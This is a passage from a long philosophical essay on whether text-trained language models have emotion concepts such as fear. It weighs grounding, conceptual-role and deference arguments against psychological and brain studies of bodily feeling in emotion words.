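These regularities exist because people mostly write about what matters to them. *Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels* reports that in one such model, the nouns closest to "tasty" included tiramisu, bruschetta and taramasalata. Someone who has never eaten taramasalata can infer that it probably tastes good, and the paper describes language as a way to experience the world by proxy. Unlike the model, though, that person has eaten other tasty things.

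Li and colleagues tested whether a language model's knowledge of emotions has this kind of structure and whether the model uses it. They used RoBERTa, a small model by today's standards, which was trained to fill in missing words in text. They gave it Reddit comments that human raters had labelled with 27 emotions and asked it yes-or-no questions about whether a comment expressed a particular emotion, such as remorse. They left the model unchanged but used labelled examples to find an effective way of putting each question. Average accuracy ranged from 68% for realisation to 96% for gratitude.

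Separately, the researchers asked people to rate the 27 emotions on 14 attributes. Two were about affect (how pleasant the emotion is and how stirred up it makes someone), six were about resemblance to stereotyped facial expressions, and six were about what typically causes the emotion. For every attribute, the researchers found units in the model whose activity varied across emotions roughly as the ratings did. When they set groups of these units to zero, usually a few thousand out of about 37,000, accuracy dropped more than when they zeroed the same number of randomly chosen units.

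Twelve of the 14 attributes contributed to the model's answers in this way. Resemblance to a disgusted face was one of the two exceptions. The model carried information about it, but silencing the relevant units did not specifically impair the model's answers. The researchers could not tell whether such information becomes useful only when combined with sensory experience. Attributes that mattered more to the model also tended to matter more in people's judgments of how similar the emotions are, with a moderate correlation of about 0.47.

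The experiment gives the partial view important support, because the structure in the model affects its judgments. Part of that structure concerns affect. The model can use the fact that grief is unpleasant even if nothing is unpleasant for it. But the people in the study judged emotion words and the model judged written comments, so both tasks relied on language, which favors a model trained on text. Li and colleagues say that their results cannot show whether feelings are rooted in language.

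Other computer models suggest that words and bodily experience each supply some useful information that the other doesn't. Dove cites several studies in which models that combined word statistics with information about sensing and acting did better than similar models with only one of the two.

### An ingredient of an emotion and an ingredient of a concept

Constructionists compare an emotion to table salt, which suggests an objection to this view. Sodium alone is not slightly salty, and having one ingredient of an emotion concept may likewise not mean having the concept to a small degree.

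The comparison with salt, however, is about emotions. The concept of fear is only one ingredient of fear, as sodium is of salt, and affect is another, like chlorine. The absence of affect in a model therefore doesn't show whether the model has the concept.

A critic can apply the same objection to the concept itself, which is made of re-enacted sensations and actions as well as abstract knowledge. If these combined the way sodium and chlorine combine into salt, abstract knowledge alone would not be a concept. Lindquist and colleagues do treat emotions as compounds, but they describe an emotion concept as a population of instances, which is closer to a collection and is still a population if it is small or lopsided.

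A more serious worry is that the abstract part of an emotion concept may depend on the bodily part. *The experiential basis of concepts* describes a family of views on which no principled gap separates bodily interaction with the world from language and concepts. If these views are right, a person's knowledge that sadness is about loss can't be separated from the life they have lived, and a model can't have the same knowledge.

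Stevan Harnad, the cognitive scientist who named the symbol grounding problem, accepts that people can learn what a word means from other words. Someone who knows horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes", but only because she learned some words directly, by sensing things and acting on them. Language models, he writes in *Language writ large* (2025), completely lack this direct grounding. In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (2025), he adds that they therefore also lack indirect grounding, the kind gained through other words, because it has to build on direct grounding. In his view, they seem to understand because they draw on an enormous store of text from people whose words are grounded.

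The table of counts shows why this argument has force. If we replaced "heart", "threat", "insult" and "flee" with four meaningless labels, every similarity would stay the same, because the arithmetic depends only on the pattern of counts. Nothing in that pattern identifies its subject as danger. Adding millions of columns would make it much less likely that any other subject fits the same pattern, but Harnad could reply that even a perfect fit between a pattern and a subject doesn't connect the two.

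Harnad's objection undermines one argument for the partial view, which moves from "this knowledge is part of a person's concept" to "the same knowledge is part of a concept in the model". A person connects "loss" to things she has lost, whereas the model connects it to more words. But this difference doesn't show that the model's knowledge isn't part of a concept. Knowing that sadness follows loss lets a reader predict that a widower in a story will grieve, and a model can make that prediction too. Harnad must also assume that a state supporting such predictions is about sadness only if its owner can pick out sad people, or losses, in the world. That assumption is about what makes words refer, so it would apply equally to "horse" and "gravel" and gives no special role to bodily feeling.

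### What "partial" could mean

People who say that a model has part of an emotion concept may mean quite different things.

They may mean that it has fewer features. A person's concept of fear includes the general link with threat, the usual causes and results, and the memory of a lurch in the stomach, while the model has only what writing conveys. Constructionists already describe incomplete concepts in humans. People with alexithymia have difficulty identifying and describing their feelings, and Lindquist and colleagues suggest two explanations. Some may have a concept of fear that covers only a narrow range of instances. Others may have a single concept of feeling bad instead of separate concepts of fear, anger and disgust.

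The first group has a thin concept of fear and the second has none, which suggests that a thin concept still counts if it distinguishes fear from similar emotions. Text-trained models do fairly well on that test, though measured gaps between them and people remain. But even the people with thin concepts have bodily instances of some sort, so the comparison doesn't settle whether someone who has none can have the concept.

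"Partial" may instead mean less precise. Written descriptions make it clear that panic is more intense than worry, but not how much more. A model could have every feature on the list but represent several of them imprecisely, just as someone might know from reviews that one chilli is hotter than another without knowing whether she could finish the hotter one. More or better text might reduce this imprecision, but it would not supply missing sensations, because it only adds descriptions of them.

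On a third interpretation, what the model has is a different kind of thing from an emotion concept and not a part of one, just as a recipe is not part of a cake. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, separate referential grounding, the link between a representation and what it is about, from other kinds of grounding, and ask whether the meaning of a model's outputs depends entirely on the people who interpret them. If a model lacks only a link to sensation, its states can still be about fear, and it has an incomplete concept of fear. If it lacks reference, its states are not about fear at all, and the third interpretation fits better.

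Several recent accounts treat the bodily basis of language as a matter of degree. In *The body in language, the language beyond the body*, Arbib and Cuccio (2026) reject a yes-or-no answer to whether language is embodied. They describe a gradient from language about practical bodily interaction to fully abstract concepts, and add that one concept may blend the two. *Ultimate Grounding of Abstract Concepts* treats language as a second pathway by which concepts acquire their grounding, and also places its contribution on a continuum. On such views, fear probably falls in the middle, since it involves both a pounding heart and the general idea of threat. Someone should then be able to learn more of the concept of fear from words than of itching, but less than of inflation. Neither account specifies how much of a concept someone must learn to count as having it.

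There may be no exact amount of knowledge required to have an emotion concept, and how much is enough may depend on what the concept is used for. Knowledge from words helps a great deal in sorting, predicting and understanding cases of an emotion that come in words, as in a novel or a letter from a worried friend. It helps less when someone has to tell from a tremor in the voice that a colleague is frightened, and a text-trained model can't receive that evidence at all. People also use the concept to work out whether their own racing heart means that they are afraid, which the model has no need to do.

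Most adults would say that a two-year-old who has plenty of feelings and says "angry", but can't yet tell angry faces from sad ones, has begun to grasp what anger is. A language model has roughly the opposite half of the concept, since it can sort many written cases but has no feelings to go with them. Anyone who credits the child with part of the concept needs a reason not to credit the model with part of it too. The best reason is that the child's word already connects to something that happens to her, but this matters only if having the concept takes more than using it well.

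## The view that use or shared language is enough

Some philosophers think a person can have the concept of fear without ever having felt fear in their body. One defence is that a concept is whatever sorts cases, supports inferences and guides action in someone's thinking, so anything that does this for fear is a concept of fear. Another is that speakers can borrow a concept by deferring to people who understand it better, as most people do with quarks. Either defence, if it works, could apply to a text-trained model.

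### Whether thinking needs senses at all

A common argument against language models is that they have no senses, that genuine thought requires senses, and that they therefore do not think. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, rejects the claim that thought requires senses. He counts interoception as a sense, so his reply also covers theories that ground all thought in the body. It runs roughly as follows:

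1. It is easy to conceive of a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never had any senses or mental imagery. It might prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers.
2. If something is conceivable in this way, it is possible unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise.
3. No current theory of thought or concepts supplies a good reason.
4. Pure thinkers are therefore possible, and thought does not require senses.

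The argument depends mainly on its third step. Barsalou's theory that all concepts are sensory would support that step, but Chalmers replies that the evidence shows only that some concepts are sensory. A sensory basis is plausible for "red" but much less so for "two", and we can learn little about other kinds of thinker from evidence about people. He gives the same reply to the claims that all thought involves the body or action. He also considers that science might find a hidden essence of thinking that involves sensing. A pure thinker would then only be "schminking", doing something that superficially resembles thinking, but he doubts that the difference would matter much.

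Chalmers compares a text-trained model to a "pure thinker/talker", a being that understands and produces language but has no other senses. Language would give such a being many more concepts than a pure thinker, which neither takes in nor produces text. It could come to think about Obama by reading that he came from Hawaii and was president until 2017, much as people do from newspapers. Chalmers argues only that models' lack of senses doesn't show that they can't think, not that actual models do think.

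His argument applies less well to fear than to prime numbers. He accepts that a pure thinker could at best partly understand sensory concepts such as "red" and "painful", through deference or through their structure. He doesn't say whether emotion concepts are sensory, but "fear" seems to be partly so, since its link with threat can be put into words while its unpleasantness is more like "painful". Applied to fear, his position is therefore close to the partial view.

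Chalmers ends with a puzzle about models that accept images. They receive images as strings of numbers, just as they receive text, and a program can convert an image file into text that a text-only model could process. It is hard to see why one format would give a model a sensory concept and the other would not. Chalmers tentatively leans towards allowing that text-only models could have sensory representations when they process such conversions. But the writing about fear in a model's training data leaves out most of what happens in the body, so it is not a conversion of this kind.

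### What a system is for

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, propose that an internal state gets its meaning from its conceptual role, which is its relations to the system's other internal states. On this view, a state inside a model would be a concept of fear because of how it connects to the model's states for "threat", "escape" and "relief". They conclude that language models probably capture important aspects of meaning.

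The philosopher Patrick Butlin asks for more than internal relations. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, cite his 2021 argument, which separates chatbots from bare language models. He takes a medical chatbot as his example:

1. To have the concept of a rash, a system must represent rashes and not merely the word "rash". It must also be able to combine this representation freely with others. Someone who can think that her skin is red and that a plant is green can also think that her skin is green.
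2. What a system represents depends on what it is for, because its states represent the things it must keep track of to succeed.
3. A language model is for continuing text, which requires only information about words.
4. A medical chatbot is for working out what is wrong with a patient, which requires information about the patient's skin.
5. A medical chatbot could therefore have the concept of a rash, but a bare language model could not.

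Butlin did not think GPT-3 showed knowledge of the world by answering about 64% of the questions in a trivia test without being shown any examples. The model might answer that Richard I was king before John only because it represents that sentences such as "John succeeded Richard I" are common. In his view, using GPT-3 to answer trivia questions also doesn't change what it is for, because that depends only on the purposes that shaped it.

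On this account, a model that only continues stories would represent the word "fear", while a chatbot for calming frightened callers would represent fear itself, because the chatbot fails if it mistakes a frightened caller for an angry one. The third step is the weakest. Keeping track of what a frightened character fears and knows, as well as which words usually follow which, may help a model predict what she does next. Butlin could reply that detailed enough information about words would produce the same predictions. But companies now train most models further, often by scoring their answers, so even on his account the models in common use are more like his chatbot than like GPT-3.

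### Whether an account by role lets in too much

Suppose a phone company has a program that looks for swearing and capital letters in complaints, labels those complaints "angry" and forwards them to a manager. The program sorts cases and guides action, but it would be absurd to say that it has the concept of anger. Butlin's requirement about combining representations excludes it, because the program cannot represent that a customer is angry with an engineer, let alone distinguish this from the engineer being angry with the customer. Language models make this distinction easily, so the requirement does not exclude them.

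A deeper problem is that two thinkers can draw all the same inferences while thinking about different things. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have drawn the same inferences with the word "water", but their words would have referred to different liquids.

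People on a similar planet could write about "fear" exactly as we do but feel something quite different when threatened. A model trained on their books would be identical to one trained on ours. Whether this is a problem depends on what fear is. If fear is a functional state that responds to threats and controls behaviour, as Adolphs holds, both planets have fear and the role account gives the right answer. If fear is essentially a feeling, as Birch insists against Barrett, the word names different things on the two planets, and neither model's use of it reflects the difference.

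One could make the role more demanding by including people's use of the concept of fear to make sense of their own racing hearts. A text-trained model would then fail, but only because the account counts that use. Someone who thinks the concept is mainly for understanding other people would leave it out, and the idea of a role gives no way to decide between the two views.

### Burge's arthritis patient

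If deference is enough, no single thinker has to hold the whole concept. Burge (1979) introduced the best-known argument for deference in *Individualism and the mental*. The argument has three steps. First, a man has had arthritis for years and has many true beliefs about it, such as that his wrists hurt more than his ankles. He also comes to believe it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised, gives up the belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

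Next, Burge imagines the same man with the same body, sensations and history, but in a community where doctors also use "arthritis" for ailments outside the joints. There, his remark about his thigh would fit the normal use of the word. Burge argues that the man in this community has no beliefs about arthritis, because nobody there has taught him a word that means arthritis. The contents of his thoughts differ between the two cases although nothing inside him does, so they must depend partly on how other people use the word.

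It follows that the man in the first case had the concept of arthritis while getting a basic fact about it wrong. The same seems true of many emotion words. A woman might call any guilty pleasure "schadenfreude", including eating cake in bed. If a friend tells her that it means pleasure at someone else's misfortune, she will probably admit that she was wrong about schadenfreude rather than insist that she was right about a private category of her own.

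But the woman has felt the emotion and Burge's patient has had the pains, though both lack part of the definition. A text-trained model has the definition without the feeling, which Butlin describes as the reverse of the usual human case. He defends the idea that a chatbot could still share our concept of a headache, but concedes that if any concepts are out of its reach, concepts of bodily sensations will be among them.

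### Mary and the concept of seeing red

The philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like. Many philosophers explain this by saying that she gains a "phenomenal concept", one that people can normally acquire only by having the experience.

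Ball (2009), in *There Are No Phenomenal Concepts*, extends Burge's reasoning to argue that Mary already had the concept in her room. He distinguishes a concept, which is a mental representation that can figure in someone's thoughts, from a conception, which is the set of beliefs that goes with it. Putnam could not tell beeches from elms, but he could think that beeches are trees, so he had the concept "beech" despite a poor conception of beeches. The argument then goes:

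1. Mary can express what she learns in ordinary words: "That is what it's like to see red." The concepts involved are therefore ones that a public language can express.
2. People can have such concepts despite misunderstanding them, because they defer to others. Some people call certain orange things red and accept correction, and some believe that nausea is a kind of pain.
3. Mary can defer to other people in the same way while she is still in her room.
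4. She can therefore have the concept without the experience.

Ball supports this with three points about Mary after her release. She could truthfully say, "I used to wonder what it's like to see red, but now I know." If her old thought and her new one used different concepts, what she now knows would not be what she had wondered about. She also seems to share beliefs with people who see colours, such as that seeing red is more like seeing black than like hearing a trumpet play middle C. And if she had gained a new concept, she would suddenly have learned a huge number of things, including that what it's like to see red is not a number, which she surely already knew.

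He makes the same argument about pain. Someone who had never felt pain could learn a word that another person had introduced for a particular pain, and form beliefs about that pain. "Fear" looks easier to learn than "pain" or "red", since so much of what people say about fear concerns threats and behaviour.

Chalmers suggested to Ball that Mary might have the concept only partly, or only by deference. Ball replies with "Lonely Mary", who has developed all her science alone and has nobody to defer to. She knows that a certain brain state goes with some experience, although she has never been in that state, and she can name the experience and theorise about it. Ball adds that people who only partly grasp a concept can normally learn more by being told, as Burge's patient did. This second reply is weaker, because Mary seems to lack something she can't learn by being told. Torin Alter later tried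 to explain Mary's situation by saying that she has not mastered the concept. Ball answers in *Consciousness and Conceptual Mastery* that no appeal to mastery will work.

For emotion concepts, however, the distinction between concept and conception matters more than who is right about Mary. Ball would count much of what constructionists call an emotion concept as part of the conception, and he grants that Mary's conception of red is impoverished because it lacks the relevant images and memories. He and a constructionist could agree on every fact about a text-trained model and still disagree about whether it has "the concept" of fear.

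Deference is also not enough if an emotion concept is what someone uses to sort, predict and understand cases. Putnam's concept of a beech didn't help him identify one. A person could likewise have the concept of schadenfreude by deference and be very bad at noticing it. Deference doesn't explain a model's ability to sort written cases of fear well, and that ability counts towards having the concept only if concepts are defined by their role.

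### The history of a model's words

Deference might still explain how a model's words can be about anything. Mandelkern and Linzen imagine ants at a picnic whose trail happens to spell out "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a student called Luke who sends the same sentence as a text message. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano, since Gödel proved this.

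Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, and it falsely attributes to him something that is true of Gödel. Luke can still refer to Peano, because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the same may be true of a model trained on that sentence. People used the words in its training data to refer to things, and that history exists whether or not the model has access to it. By the same reasoning, "fear" in a model's output could refer to fear.

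They don't claim to have proved this. It depends on whether a model counts as part of a linguistic community, and their main evidence is that models converse in ordinary ways. They also limit the claim to a model's words, leaving open whether the model itself refers to anything. Showing that a model's words refer would not show that the model has the concepts. A recorded voice on a train can refer to the next station, but neither the recording nor the loudspeaker has the concept of a station. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) raises a related objection. It accepts that inherited history may connect a model's words to earlier human uses, but finds that this leaves something underdescribed.

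### What it takes to defer

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless*, argue that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meanings, that language models cannot plausibly have these intentions, and that deference cannot take their place. They also point out that someone can intend to refer to a thing while knowing nothing about its nature. Luke, for example, surely means to talk about whoever the sentence he read was about. The cases of ignorance that support deference therefore don't show that intentions are unnecessary.

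Mandelkern and Linzen have a good answer to a more demanding requirement, that speakers must intend to refer to whatever fits their main beliefs. If that were required, Luke would be talking about Gödel. But their answer doesn't count against the weaker requirement that speakers intend to use a word as other people use it.

Butlin replaces the intention to defer with a disposition to change how one uses a word on learning that people who know better use it differently. He imagines a chatbot that calls a mark made with a marker pen a tattoo, is told that this is wrong, and stops. Current chatbots accept this kind of correction readily, though usually only within one conversation. Training also pushes a model to use words as people do, but that includes their common mistakes. If most writers in its training data used "schadenfreude" for guilty pleasures, the model would too. Someone who defers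 wants to use the word correctly, and will follow a dictionary over her friends. Models often do the same when someone shows them the dictionary, so they seem to meet Butlin's standard. Whether they meet a stricter standard that requires an intention depends on whether an intention is more than a stable disposition of this kind.

Deference also seems to require some understanding, or a child who just repeated the sound "fear" would have the concept. Putnam thought a speaker needs at least a rough idea of what sort of thing the word stands for. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that inferences from one word to another are what a language model should learn best. In a thesis on emotions and values, Blaiklock (2023) also requires recognition, so someone who can recite the definition of torture but keeps failing to recognise obvious cases does not have the concept. A text-trained model would probably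 pass this test too, provided the cases were in writing.

Blaiklock also separates how a concept first arises from how a particular person acquires it. Perhaps nobody would have come up with the concept of the pitiful if nobody had ever felt pity. But once the concept exists, someone who has never felt pity might pick it up from others. So a model's dependence on writers who have felt fear is not in itself a reason to deny that it has the concept of fear.

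### Grounding through function and history

Coelho Mollo and Millière's answer to the vector grounding problem combines elements of both approaches. They distinguish five kinds of grounding and consider the referential kind, which links a state to what it is about, the most important. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), they think some models trained only on language can achieve it without a body, through their causal and historical relations to the world.

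On this kind of theory, a state represents something if it carries information about that thing and exists in its present form because it carries that information. Tree rings carry information about past rainfall, but they don't represent it, because trees didn't develop rings to record rainfall. A fuel gauge does represent the fuel level, because somebody built it to track that level.

Suppose people score a chatbot's replies to distressed users, and it gets better scores when one of its internal states tracks whether the user is frightened. Training then strengthens that state because it tracks fear in actual people. On this account, the state is about fear, not just the word, although neither the chatbot nor the training program has ever been afraid. Experiments on emotion vectors can test whether models contain such states. Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument relies heavily on training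 with human feedback, though they allow that some models could be grounded in limited areas without it.

This deals with two of the earlier difficulties. The recorded voice on the train has words with the right history, but nothing has shaped an internal state in it to track stations. On the imaginary planet where threats produce a different feeling, training would shape the model's state to track that feeling, so two identical models could have states about different things. This also gives an answer to Harnad's objection about words learned only from other words.

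But on this theory, even the phone company's complaint filter might have a state about anger, because somebody built it to detect angry customers. Having a state about an emotion is therefore not enough for having a concept of it. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that it is, and they take no position on whether language models understand anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* raises the question of what grounding achieves if it is not evidence of understanding. Grounding at least secures reference, which even part of a concept of fear requires, but how much more a model needs is an open question.

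### Irene on the ice

The philosopher Peter Goldie invented an emotional counterpart to Mary named Irene. In *Emotions, feelings and intentionality* (2002), he uses the comparison to argue that emotional feelings involve a special way of thinking about their objects. As Blaiklock recounts, Irene is an ice scientist whose upbringing was so sheltered that she has never been afraid. She knows all the dangers of walking on ice, that people in danger usually feel afraid, and that fear usually makes them try to escape. Then one day she feels fear for the first time while out on the ice.

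Goldie thinks that Irene now knows what it is like to be afraid. She can imagine someone else's fear from the inside, and she can think of the ice as dangerous "in a fearful way". Before, she had a theoretical concept of fear. In a chapter of *Thinking about Feeling*, Goldie says such a concept picks out an emotional experience by its causes and effects and leaves out what it is like. He says a Martian incapable of emotion would be satisfied with a complete account of human beings in these terms. On an account by role, a text-trained model would have something close to a theoretical concept of this kind.

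Goldie says he speaks of Irene gaining a new concept only to make the point vivid, and he denies that she ends up with two utterly distinct concepts. Experiencing fear gives her a new way of thinking, which absorbs and transforms the old one, as when someone suddenly sees a hidden shape in a drawing. Blaiklock prefers to say that she has one concept throughout and gains a further understanding of it. On either description, she already had some concept of fear before she was afraid, so her case doesn't support the all-or-nothing version of the hollow view.

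Goldie also claims that fear transforms Irene's thinking about danger, which is harder to accept. The ice is dangerous for the same reasons as before, and she already knew them. Blaiklock suggests on Goldie's behalf that Irene may now be able to recognise danger by feeling afraid, as Mary can recognise red things by looking at them, but finds no reason to think that this transforms what Irene already understood. There is a stronger case that her understanding of fear itself changes, because how fear feels is a fact about fear.

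The change might still make no difference to what she can predict. Chalmers suspects that an ideal reasoner in Mary's position could answer every question about red before leaving the room. Similarly, an ideal Irene might predict frightened people's behavior as well before her walk as after it. Real people are not ideal reasoners, and some lack fear, so psychologists can investigate whether those people understand it less well.

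Unlike a text-trained model, Irene has presumably been angry, pleased and disappointed, and she has a body that has been cold and in pain. If a friend told her that fear is a little like missing a step in the dark, with a strong wish to be somewhere else, she could begin to imagine it. Blaiklock finds Goldie's arguments insufficient to show that understanding danger requires fear in particular, but defends the more general claim that someone who had never had any emotional experience would not understand evaluative concepts, such as the shameful and the pitiful. Imagination can extend that understanding from emotions a person has had to ones they have not. If the same is true of emotion concepts, Irene could understand a good deal about fear before she felt it, whereas a text-trained model would have no feelings to start from.

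## Is bodily feeling part of human emotion concepts?

Psychologists have tested how much people draw on bodily feeling when they think about emotions. The views described so far make different predictions. On the all-or-nothing version of the hollow view, the concept of fear consists of bodily instances, so people should draw on the body whenever they use the concept, and someone who can't should fail at every use. On the partial view and the graded version of the hollow view, losing the bodily content should damage some uses and spare others. For example, a person might become worse at recognising her own fear but still expect a threatened stranger to run. If competent use is enough for having the concept, bodily content may be common in people, but anyone who can sort, predict and understand fear without it has the whole concept.

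All of these views allow bodily content in human emotion concepts, so finding it doesn't decide between them, though finding none would be a serious problem for constructionism. The views differ on what happens when the bodily content is missing or not functioning, and much less of the evidence is about that.

### What people report about emotion words

Connell, Lynott and Banks (2018), in *Interoception*, analysed ratings of 32,229 English words and short phrases. Participants rated from 0 to 5 how much they experienced each one by hearing, tasting, touching, smelling, seeing and "sensations inside the body". Sensations inside the body received the highest of the six ratings for only 8.6% of the words and phrases.

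The researchers then picked out 547 emotion words and matched each with a non-emotional word of the same word class that was about as abstract and about as pleasant or unpleasant. They matched "angst" with "trickery", for example. Bodily sensation scored highest for 64.0% of the emotion words but only 16.3% of the matched words, so the difference can't be due simply to emotion words being abstract or unpleasant. The share varied a great deal from one emotion to another:

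| Kind of emotion | Number of words | Share for which bodily sensation scored highest |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | 57 | 86.0% |
| Sadness | 62 | 85.5% |
| Happiness | 66 | 65.2% |
| Disgust | 33 | 54.5% |
| Love | 31 | 41.9% |
| Anger | 35 | 40.0% |
| Surprise | 21 | 38.1% |

Bodily sensation still received at least moderate ratings, on average, in every group. But if emotion concepts depend on bodily feeling, these figures suggest that some depend on it much more than others. A text-trained model would then be missing more of fear than of surprise.

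However, the ratings may reflect what people know about emotions rather than what their emotion concepts are made of. Bodily sensation also scored highest for "heroin" and "diabetes". Most raters had presumably never taken heroin, so they must have relied on what they had heard about it. Someone who knew fear only from books could rate "fear" the same way.

Connell and colleagues considered a related worry, that people mention bodily sensation only because a researcher has asked about it. They used existing data on 19,041 of the words, from tasks in which people decided whether a string of letters was a real word or read a word aloud. People generally recognise a word faster if they strongly experience what it stands for through at least one sense. Adding bodily sensation to the five senses improved predictions of both speed and accuracy in both tasks. The researchers calculated that the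 data were at least two million times more likely with bodily sensation included than without it.

The tasks gave participants no reason to think about sensations inside their bodies, so the ratings do capture something that affects ordinary reading. That may not be bodily feeling, though, because the analysis controlled for each word's frequency and length but not for how emotional it was. Winkielman, Davis and Coulson (2023), in *Moving thoughts*, cite evidence that people process emotionally charged abstract words faster than neutral ones. Readers might recognise "terror" quickly because it matters to them, without re-enacting the feeling.

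Another method is to ask people to list a concept's features, which lets them choose what seems important. Kelly, Kenett and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptual structure of emotions*, collected such lists for emotion concepts, other abstract concepts and concrete concepts. They expected internal bodily states to set emotions such as sadness apart from ideas such as equality and tyranny. The mix of features differed among the three kinds of concept, though the researchers call the differences subtle. This result fits their hypothesis but doesn't confirm it, because the mix could also differ if people mentioned causes or behaviour more often for some kinds of concept than for others.

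Kelly and colleagues also tested a prediction they drew from constructionism. If cases of an emotion vary as much as constructionists say, people should list more varied features for emotions than for other things. But the lists for emotion concepts varied less. This is some evidence against the idea that fear is a large collection of cases with no best example. A constructionist could reply that a feature list is a summary, and that people who share a language learn to summarise fear in similar terms, however much their own fears differ. All the participants were native English speakers, so the study can't rule this out.

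But if the reply is right, the lists are evidence of shared verbal knowledge, which a language model could also have, so they no longer show much about remembered bodily instances.

### Heartbeats and the meaning of words

If people consult their bodies to understand emotional words, those who sense their bodies more accurately might understand those words more easily. Barca, Diana and colleagues (2026), in *Interoceptive grounding of conceptual knowledge*, tested this with 38 women in Rome. The women first counted their heartbeats silently, without taking their pulse, while a machine recorded the real number. Counting 45 of 60 heartbeats would score 0.75. The average score was 0.44.

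The women then saw 40 Italian words and moved a mouse to "internal" if they experienced the word through sensations inside the body, or to "external" if they experienced it through the five senses. Ten words were emotional, such as "infancy", and ten were philosophical, such as "destiny". The rest named concrete things, such as a shop or a cave. The women chose "external" 17% of the time for emotional words and 27% of the time for philosophical ones. When they chose "internal", they took about 1.7 seconds for both kinds. The mouse's path, which tends to bend towards the other answer when someone is undecided, did not differ either.

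Barca and colleagues call their task implicit, but they ask people directly in the instructions where they experience each word, so the task shares the main weakness of the ratings. Their emotional words, such as "infancy", also evoke emotions without naming them, which makes them poor substitutes for words like "fear".

The researchers had predicted that women who counted their heartbeats well would be faster and more likely to classify abstract words, especially emotional ones, as internal. But heartbeat scores were reliably related to performance only for concrete words. This is only weak evidence against a role for the body, because the sample was small and few of the women counted well. Sensing one's heartbeat in the moment is also a different ability from remembering how fear felt, and the simulation account requires only the memory.

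Experiments by Caterina Villani and colleagues suggest a larger role for the body. People monitored their heartbeat or squeezed a ball while working with words. According to Winkielman and colleagues, monitoring the heartbeat interfered especially with emotion-related concepts, while squeezing the ball interfered with more concrete ones. In the experiment that Barca and colleagues describe, however, participants rated how difficult the words were. Monitoring a heartbeat can make a word seem harder even if the person understands it just as well.

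### Emotion words in the brain

Lee and Satpute (2024), in *More than labels*, scanned the brains of 25 people as they read ten emotion words, including "anger", "guilt" and "pride". The researchers asked them to rate how pleasant or how good each emotion was, but did not try to make them feel it. Each word appeared eight times over two scanning runs. For each brain region, the researchers checked whether the activity for a word in one run was more like the activity for the same word in the other run than like the activity for different words. If so, the region carried information about which word the person was reading.

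After allowing for pleasantness and word length, the researchers still found such information in 21 of 27 regions. These included parts of the postcentral gyrus, a strip of cortex that receives touch and other signals from the body. Some theorists think such areas also carry information about felt emotion.

The strongest effect was in an area at the back of the brain that helps process what words look like. This effect could reflect spelling rather than meaning, because the word "fear" has the same letters every time it appears. Controlling for word length doesn't rule this out. Some of the other regions could also have been responding to something besides an emotion's meaning.

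Lee and Satpute say their findings are consistent with theories in which emotion words play a constitutive role in emotion. But they explain this role by saying that words "catalyze" the formation of emotion concepts. A catalyst is not part of what it helps to form, so their explanation fits a causal role better than a constitutive one.

Lee and Satpute also point out that the regions resemble those found in earlier studies of people feeling emotions. Reading "fear" may partly re-enact fear, or the earlier studies may have partly measured what people know about fear, since a frightening film brings that to mind as well. Comparing reading and feeling in the same people could help settle this, but their study did not include a condition in which people felt the emotions.

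An objection that Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza made in 2008 would apply even to a clear overlap. On their account, a reader first retrieves an abstract concept, and brain activity may then spread to sensory and motor areas without helping her understand it. Similarly, reading a menu can make someone's mouth water, but this doesn't help her understand the menu.

Winkielman and colleagues distinguish this from two other explanations. The bodily activity might be part of the concept, or it might be separate but still useful, for instance in working out further consequences once a reader has grasped the meaning. Brain scans often fit all three. In *Do Words Stink?*, Ziegler, Montant and colleagues found that the same part of the left anterior insula responded when people saw disgusted faces and when they read words with disgusting content. The insula is a region deep in the brain that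 processes signals from inside the body, so this finding is expected under the simulation account. It would also be expected if the words caused a little real disgust after people had understood them.

### Interfering with bodily responses

Winkielman and colleagues describe several experiments that suggest blocking bodily activity affects understanding, which it should not do if that activity is only a side effect. When people could not move their lower face freely, they became worse at sorting words related to happiness and disgust, but not those related to anger, which people express more with the brow. Botox injections in a frowning muscle slowed people's reading of sentences about sad and angry situations, but not happy ones. General discomfort would not produce such a selective pattern.

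These effects could still arise after people have understood the words, while they decide on an answer. To test this, the same three researchers measured the N400, a brain wave that appears within half a second of a word and is larger when the word's meaning is harder to retrieve. Participants read sentences about events such as a woman finding either cash or bugs in her old coat. Preventing people from smiling affected the N400 only for the happy sentences.

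But the effect appeared at the last word of the sentence, not at the word that made it happy, such as "cash". If the concept were simply the bodily re-enactment, the effect should have started at "cash". The effect also didn't change how good or bad people judged the events to be. Winkielman and colleagues conclude that bodily responses play a real but small role, which depends on what someone is trying to do.

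An experiment by Paula Niedenthal and colleagues supports this conclusion. They asked people to list features of emotion words such as "frustration", either for a close friend who wanted the "hot" features or for someone like a supervisor who wanted the "cold" ones. Both groups gave suitable features, but the facial muscles of those writing for a friend responded more. People can apparently describe an emotion well with relatively little facial response. Even people with Möbius syndrome, who are born with facial paralysis, generally recognise other people's expressions as well as anyone else, although some do worse at fine distinctions.

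Moving the face is different from feeling a knot in the stomach, however, and people with Möbius syndrome presumably still feel afraid. In *Emotional and Social Dimension of Abstract concepts meet with Interoception*, Mancano and Papagno interfered with something closer to inner feeling by using magnetic pulses to briefly reduce activity in the anterior insula of 25 people. Each person received 15 minutes of real stimulation and 15 minutes of sham stimulation on each side of the head. For the sham, the researchers put a three-centimetre wooden block between the magnetic coil and the scalp, so that hardly any current reached the brain.

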